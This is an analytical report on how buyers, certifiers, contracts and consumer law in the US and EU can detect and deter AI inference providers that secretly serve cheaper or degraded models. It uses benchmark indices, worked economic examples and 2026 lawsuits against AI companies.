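OpenRouter has checked billions of tool calls in its customers' traffic. Roughly every five minutes, it compares the hosts of each model on speed, the validity of their tool calls and their scores on two benchmarks, looking for hosts far from the median. If five hosts return valid calls 99, 98, 98, 97 and 85 percent of the time, the median is 98 and the hosts' median distance from it is one point. The last host is 13 points away and would go to the back of the queue for requests.

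This penalty can reach a host within minutes, without a public scandal. But the standard is relative, so a fault shared by most hosts of a model becomes the norm. A cheaper substitute that formats its calls correctly could also pass that part of the comparison.

OpenRouter publishes each host's tool-call accuracy, but it lets hosts see and respond to its full data before publishing that data. In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) calls the hosts long-term partners and says OpenRouter doesn't believe any of them has intentionally reduced quality. By contrast, the operator of another gateway, Glama, says in a comment on the Hacker News thread *Kimi vendor verifier* that Glama removed all its third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". The comment offers no evidence, and OpenRouter has a commercial reason to think well of its partners.

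Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has no hosting business to protect. In August 2026 it launched an index that shows how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. The company runs the published weights on its own machines, gives the same tests to this reference copy and to each host, and reports the host's score as a percentage of the reference score. The current version uses 500 tool-calling tasks repeated 3 times, 250 hard academic questions repeated 10 times, and 25 questions about long documents repeated 25 times, and it includes a margin of error with each result (Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*).

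The first results differed greatly by model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the worst scored half the reference or less on the academic questions. For gpt-oss-120b, 16 hosts scored between 70 and 101 percent (Artificial Analysis, *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*). The cheapest host, CoreWeave, scored 98 percent at about 4 cents per million tokens, and the most expensive, Cloudflare, scored 70 percent at 39 cents. DeepInfra scored 97 percent with its standard service and 84 percent with a faster one.

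Hosts sometimes improve after a poor result. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that in 2025 Amazon's Bedrock service trailed the leading hosts of gpt-oss-120b by 6.3 percentage points on a science test and by about 10 on a mathematics test. In the 2026 index, Bedrock had the highest score. Clark shows that the gaps between hosts of this model narrowed within about a month of the first published results. Publication may have helped, but hosts usually improve their set-up in the weeks after a model's release anyway.

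A score of 98 percent doesn't rule out a quantized copy, and each result applies only to the date of the test.

### Does certified quality pay?

A host that runs a model at full precision has higher costs, and it can recover them only if buyers will pay for the difference. In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang and colleagues model two firms that each choose between low and high quality. High quality reduces errors but costs more and slows the service. A high-quality firm can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it, and the rest see only the price and the delay.

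Let v be the value to a user of fewer errors, c the extra cost of serving that user, w the cost to the user of a longer wait, and λ the share of users who understand the certificate. If one firm raises its quality and the other doesn't, the first firm's profit rises only if

λ × v > c + w,

and by enough to pay for developing the better service and for the certificate itself. Suppose v is 6 cents per request, c is 2 and w is 1. High quality then creates a net benefit of 3 cents per request, but it pays only if more than half of users understand the certificate. If only a fifth do, both firms stay with low quality. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap when the market settles on low quality although one high-quality firm would leave society better off.

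The firm can spend more on certification to reach more users, but the cost rises with the square of the effort, so doubling the effect quadruples the cost. A common standard that makes certificates easier to compare can also raise λ. A minimum quality standard would end the trap too, but it would take the cheap service away from users who are happy with it.

Firms in this model always deliver the quality they certify, so it can't explain substitution, but it does explain why a host may earn nothing extra for being honest. In practice, users may not have to understand the certificate. If a reseller's software sends requests to hosts with good test results, those hosts gain customers who have never looked at the results.

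### Test questions hidden in live traffic

Hosts can treat a test differently from ordinary requests only if they recognise it. Sarantinos's compressed-kilobyte market would leave quality to a separate institution, which would therefore hide its test questions among real requests. A program would generate each question and its answer just before use, so no list of questions could leak. These questions would make up about 0.05 percent of traffic, and the institution would send more if it became suspicious. Sarantinos works for the company Veltisto and has a commercial interest in the proposal.

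At 0.05 percent of requests, a host with a million requests a month would get 500 questions. Suppose the advertised model answers 90 percent of them correctly and a cheaper substitute 50 percent. The standard error of the monthly score is about 1.3 percentage points. Full substitution would lower the score by 40 points, which would be obvious. Substitution on 10 percent of requests would lower it by 4 points, or three standard errors. Substitution on 5 percent would lower it by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. A host with 100,000 requests a month would get 50 questions, and a 10 percent substitution would usually go undetected.

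A host could learn to tell the test questions from customers' requests, though Sarantinos argues that it can't. Generating new questions only prevents the host from memorising the answers. Sarantinos suggests puzzles in invented programming languages, which few customers would send. The institution would have to disguise its questions well, perhaps by basing them on real work.

### Who checks the certifier?

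All of these certifiers have their own interests. Moonshot sells access to the same models as the hosts it tests, and its own API is the standard they must match. Its newsletter about the test, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), also promotes that API. OpenRouter earns money from traffic to the hosts it ranks. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and custom tests of models, chips and providers, and its *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) advertises that leading AI companies trust the company. Some of the companies it ranks may therefore be its customers.

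Under Sarantinos' proposal, sellers would never pay for their grades. The institution would buy inference wholesale, sell it to customers at a slightly higher price and keep the difference. This makes it a reseller as well as a certifier, so it could earn more by buying from a cheaper host and inflating the grade. Sarantinos expects customers to leave if service is poor, but admits that a bad institution's customers "may never find out". The condition g < q × F then applies to the certifier, and q may again be small.

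Credit-rating agencies show the danger of letting sellers pay for their own certification. Companies that issue bonds pay for their ratings and can choose among agencies, which gives each agency a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Investors did eventually judge the agencies, but too late, according to Sarantinos.

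Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products, began with better incentives. Insurers set it up in 1894 because they had to pay for fires in the buildings they covered, so a lenient test would have cost them money. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but a fire can still expose a bad one. A wrong grade for a language model may never cause anything as visible as a fire. The grade also goes out of date faster than a toaster's, because the toaster keeps its design after the test, while a host can change its model within hours.

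The closest equivalent to those insurers would be a group of large buyers that jointly paid for audits and bore the losses if the auditor was careless. The buyers would also need to keep their test questions secret. Half of Moonshot's 4,000 tool-calling requests are public, so a host could recognise them and treat them differently. Moonshot could check for this by comparing each host's results on the public and private halves.

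Outsiders can check a certifier more easily if it publishes its methods. Artificial Analysis lists the chips, software versions and settings behind each reference copy, so anyone with similar equipment can repeat the reference test. It has published a set-up for Kimi K3, whose developer runs its own tests. If a host of a Kimi model passed one company's test and failed the other's, buyers would have reason to question both the host and the testers.

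## What can contracts, liability and consumer law do?

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, a liable seller cannot supply a service that fails to meet the buyer's need. Legal liability is much weaker, because a seller can still supply the wrong service and will have to pay only if the buyer notices, can prove it and thinks the claim is worth the trouble.

Payment by results would be the nearest thing to the economists' version. Suppose a buyer pays only for code that passes its tests, and the provider can use either of two models. One costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds half the time, while the other costs 6 cents and succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the buyer pays 10 cents per success, the provider earns on average 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 cents per attempt with the cheaper model and 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3 cents with the better one, so it uses the cheaper one. At 15 cents per success, it earns 6.5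 cents with the cheaper model and 7.5 cents with the better one, so it switches. The buyer never pays for a failure, but the price determines which model runs. Payment by results also requires a way to check each answer, and it does not help a scientist who needs answers from a particular model.

Damages for serving a different model would protect the scientist, because the provider would have to pay even if the answers were good. But someone would have to establish which model ran.

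### What API contracts promise

Anthropic promises little about its API in its *Commercial Terms of Service*. It warrants that it has the authority to enter into the contract and that doing so does not break its own corporate rules. Otherwise, it provides the service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or complete. It does not promise to serve the named model or to run it at a given precision, and the terms give customers no right to audit. Price changes take effect after 30 days, or sooner if Anthropic notifies the customer directly, but the terms set no notice period for changes to a model.

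Anthropic's technical documentation is more specific and describes a full model ID as one fixed set of weights. A customer could argue that this description is part of what they bought. The fees clause may offer a stronger argument. It requires customers to pay the rates on Anthropic's pricing page, which lists a separate rate for each model. Charging Fable's rate for an answer from Opus would therefore arguably break the contract, even if there were no warranty.

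OpenAI's former *Business Terms* warranted that its services would match their documentation "in all material respects". In a May 2025 version of the agreement that replaced them, OpenAI promised to notify customers of any update that "materially reduces" what the services can do. Customers then had five business days to give 30 days' notice that they were leaving. Swapping the model might not have counted as a material reduction if most answers stayed the same. The version for US government buyers adds a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service they have contracted for. In August 2026, fees were non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provided otherwise, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks changes to the company's contracts.

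Both developers limit what a customer can recover. Anthropic caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but this cap matters little in a substitution case, because the overcharge is smaller than the fees. Its exclusion of lost profits and the cost of buying a replacement service matters more. A company that released faulty software because a weaker model had written it could therefore recover only a small part of its loss. California law, which applies to most of Anthropic's customers outside Europe, does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud, so a developer that substituted deliberately might lose the protection of these limits.

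Disputes go to private arbitration, and customers give up the right to join a class action. Some clauses could also discourage audits. Anthropic forbids customers from reverse engineering its services, and OpenAI's old terms banned attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services. Sending ordinary questions and comparing the answers probably counts as neither, but a cautious buyer would want written permission.

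For open-weight models, the most useful promise is often in the host's product listing. If a host advertises 16-bit weights, a buyer can hold it to that description more easily than to a general promise of quality.

### Bans on resale

Developers generally forbid customers to resell access without permission. Anthropic's commercial terms let customers build the API into their own products but not resell the service itself without Anthropic's approval. Its consumer terms also ban resale (Anthropic), and OpenAI's agreement bars customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts.

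These bans give a developer grounds to close a reseller's account, but they do little for the reseller's customers, who have no contract with the developer. They may make substitution harder to detect, because an unauthorised reseller cannot reveal its supplier without risking its account. A reseller that sells answers from GLM-4-9B as GPT-5 is not reselling OpenAI's service, so OpenAI would have to rely on trademark or false-advertising law instead.

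Customers of unofficial services would struggle to enforce any contract with them, and even a buyer with excellent evidence may not know whom to sue. Zhang and colleagues found a valid corporate registration for only one of the 17 unofficial services they identified. Such services often have no terms of service or privacy policy and take payment through an individual's Alipay or WeChat account.

### Deception law in the United States

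The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. Secretly serving a cheaper model under an expensive model's name fits this definition well, since buyers choose a model by its name and pay the price listed for it.

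Disclosure helps a seller only if customers are likely to see it. 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, suggests that the FTC's doctrine may apply to a provider that buries a downgrade in its documentation and makes it the default. It cites OpenRouter as an example of an unfavourable default, because buyers there have to opt out of quantized weights.

The FTC can protect small businesses as well as individuals. But buyers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover their money. The FTC also has many other cases to pursue. Its best-known AI actions concern exaggerated claims about what a product can do, such as DoNotPay's claim to offer a "robot lawyer". Such claims are easier to disprove than a claim about which weights ran on a private server.

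Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every American state has adopted for sales, a description of goods creates a warranty that the goods will match it. If this rule applied to AI inference, a buyer who was served a different model would not have to show that it was worse. However, the rule covers movable goods, and 商傳媒 reports that lawyers usually class AI models as services. Some courts have applied sales law to software, but a call to a model on someone else's computer looks even less like a sale of goods. The buyer is left with ordinary contract law, where the wording of the agreement matters more.

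State consumer laws can cover services and allow private lawsuits, but many protect only people who buy for personal use. A programmer who pays for an API with their own money but uses it for work may not qualify.

### European rules

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading consumers about the main characteristics of a product, including a digital service, if this is likely to change what they buy. It also lets courts and authorities require a trader to provide evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as false if that evidence is missing or inadequate. A provider that advertised a named model could therefore have to show that it served that model.

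Directive 2019/770, on digital content and digital services, requires a service supplied to consumers to match its description in the contract and to have the quality and performance that consumers can reasonably expect of such a service. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the trader must supply the newest version available when they make the contract, so a consumer who wants an older model needs the contract to specify it. If the service does not conform, the trader must fix it. If the trader fails to do so, the consumer can get a price reduction or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract.

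The directive also sets conditions for changes to a service during the contract that go beyond what is needed to keep it in conformity. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the change must cost the consumer nothing extra, and the trader must explain it clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the trader must give notice reasonably far in advance, and the consumer has 30 days to end the contract free of charge. The consumer does not have this right if the trader lets them keep the unchanged version. Under these rules, a company could move a consumer's subscription to a cheaper model, but it would have to tell the consumer.

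For a service supplied over a period, the trader has the burden of proving that it conformed during that period. But according to the directive's preamble, the consumer must still provide evidence that the service does not conform, and is spared only from proving that the fault existed at the relevant time. A consumer who suspects a swap because the answers seem worse probably lacks the evidence to make the trader respond.

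The main obstacle is again that both directives protect people acting outside their trade or profession, while most API customers are businesses. A freelance developer calling an API for a client is not covered, unlike a student who subscribes to a chatbot to plan a holiday. Member states may extend the rules on digital services to start-ups and small firms. Another EU directive protects businesses from misleading advertising but does not give them the same contractual rights.

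### The lawsuits of 2026

As of early December 2026, no known lawsuit had accused an API seller of secretly serving a different model from the one requested. The closest was a proposed class action against Perplexity, an AI search company, over its $20-a-month subscription. The complaint alleges that Perplexity rerouted queries through less capable models without adequate disclosure and sharply cut access to its research feature (Daily Journal, *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits*, 2026). The two users who sued say the cuts came partway through fixed-term contracts (Konnath, *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, 2026). Subscribers may have weaker expectations about which model answers than an API buyer who names one in every request.

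A case against Anthropic has gone further. Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith sued over its Max subscriptions, which the company advertised as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan. The multiples applied to each five-hour session, but the plans also had a weekly limit. The plaintiffs calculated that, for one model, the 5x plan gave only 3.5 times as much use per week as Pro, and the 20x plan only 6 times as much. Anthropic replied that it had never promised fixed usage rates (Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*).

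In November, a judge let much of the case continue. The *Order on Motion to Dismiss* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the advertising "plausibly misleading" because people who pay monthly could reasonably expect the multiple to apply to the month. Anthropic had disclosed the session limit, but two links away from its main sales pages. The claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation survived, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*. The judge dismissed claims under two other California laws, on unfair business practices and false advertising, and rejected the argument that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during a billing period.

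The ruling does not decide whether Anthropic broke the law, but it suggests how a court might treat a model's name. A name is a more definite promise than "more usage", and a notice in distant documentation may not cancel it. The ruling also shows how narrow consumer protection can be. The judge rejected Anthropic's argument that its subscriptions were neither goods nor services under California's consumer statute, but he dismissed Kahn's claim under that statute, with permission to amend, because Kahn had not shown that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes.

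Another proposed class action concerns what a provider owes customers when quality drops by accident. In spring 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, complained that it had become much worse, and an executive at the chip maker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic acknowledged faults that had weakened the tool's reasoning and made it lose context. The subscriber Isabelo Pascual then sued because the company had charged full price without refunds, according to Drecksler (2026), in *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers*. Pascual can cite Anthropic's admission, but a buyer who suspects a covert swap usually has none and must rely on tests.

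### Why the evidence is hard to use

The sums at stake for one buyer are tiny. Suppose a company sends a provider 20,000 requests a month for Claude Fable 5.2, and the provider answers a tenth of them with Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 costs 1.4 cents less per request, the company overpays by $28 a month, or $336 a year. That would not pay for many hours of a lawyer's time, let alone an expert in statistics.

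In a civil case, the buyer normally has to show that a breach is more likely than not. A single failed audit may not be enough, because when few hosts cheat, many of those that fail are honest. Repeated failures are stronger evidence, unless an honest host's unusual settings cause them all.

Intent is even harder to prove, but a buyer doesn't need to prove it for an ordinary breach of contract. A reseller deceived by its own supplier could therefore still owe the buyer a refund, and could then claim against that supplier. Fraud can bring punitive damages, but it requires proof that the seller knew the model wasn't the one promised.

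Audits are more useful for starting a case than for winning one. A US plaintiff whose claim survives an early motion to dismiss can demand the provider's internal documents, such as routing rules, server logs and suppliers' invoices. An invoice for the cheaper model could settle the case even if thousands of the model's answers could not. Arbitrators usually allow much less access to such documents, so an arbitration clause can keep the buyer from getting the best available evidence.

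### What would make liability a stronger deterrent?

Collective actions would solve the problem of small claims. Suppose the provider in the example has 1,000 customers like this company, so it gains $336,000 a year. If one customer in 100 pursues a claim and wins, the provider repays only $3,360. A class action could recover the whole amount. EU law lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers, but business customers would need another route. US courts generally enforce waivers like the one in Anthropic's terms.

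If the provider has only a 25 percent chance of losing in court, it must stand to lose four times its gain, or $1.34 million, to be deterred. Ordinary contract damages only compensate the buyer. The parties cannot rely on writing a larger sum into the contract, because courts often refuse to enforce an agreed payment far above a reasonable estimate of the buyer's loss.

A legislature can set statutory damages, a fixed sum that a buyer receives without proving the size of the loss. In the example, $1,344 per customer would be enough. The total depends heavily on whether the sum applies per customer or per request. US law on unwanted telephone calls allows $500 per call, and at $500 per substituted request the same provider would owe $12 billion. Damages that large could quickly ruin an honest company that had a routing fault. A law could spare providers that report a fault promptly and refund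 customers, but a dishonest provider would then have a reason to describe its substitutions as faults.

Honest providers also pay for wrong verdicts. If a provider with 1,000 customers had a 1 percent chance each year of wrongly losing such a case, it would pay an average of about $13,400 a year and would probably pass this on to customers. Small hosts might find insurance expensive or leave the market.

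Shifting the burden of proof would help buyers most where the provider has the evidence. After an agreed number of failed audits, for instance, a court could presume that the provider had substituted another model unless it showed what it had run. A host of an open-weight model could answer with attestation reports or cryptographic proofs. The developer of a closed model might have to show its logs and weights to a neutral expert. If one failed test shifted the burden, rivals could use weak complaints to force honest companies to produce such evidence.

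Any of these rules would be easier to apply if providers were required to keep signed records. For every request, the provider could record the time, the model name, the precision, and hashes of the weights, hidden prompt, input and answer. The records would not contain the customers' text. At 500 bytes per record, a million requests a month would take up 6 gigabytes a year, so storage would cost very little. Most of the expense would come from changing the serving software, protecting the signing keys and making sure that resellers and hosts pass the records along.

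商傳媒 reports calls for a hardware-signed record of this kind, partly because lawyers may need to show a court which system produced a document. US evidence rules let a party authenticate a computer record by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results, which is difficult if nobody knows which model or numerical precision was in use. EU law presumes that data with a qualified electronic seal, a certified digital signature for organisations, came from the named organisation and has not changed since.

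A provider could still sign a false record, but it would have committed itself to one account before anyone complained. Investigators could check that account against invoices, chip usage and statements from former employees. If a reseller had signed 50,000 records naming Fable in a month when it bought only 30,000 Fable requests, the buyer could show that some records were false without a statistical test.

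Large buyers can negotiate protections without new legislation. Their contract can specify the hash of the weights and the precision, require notice before either changes, and let an independent auditor inspect a random sample of records. It can also require a reseller to obtain the same rights from its suppliers. Small customers who accept standard terms online lack this bargaining power, but a marketplace could negotiate these rights for everyone who buys through it.
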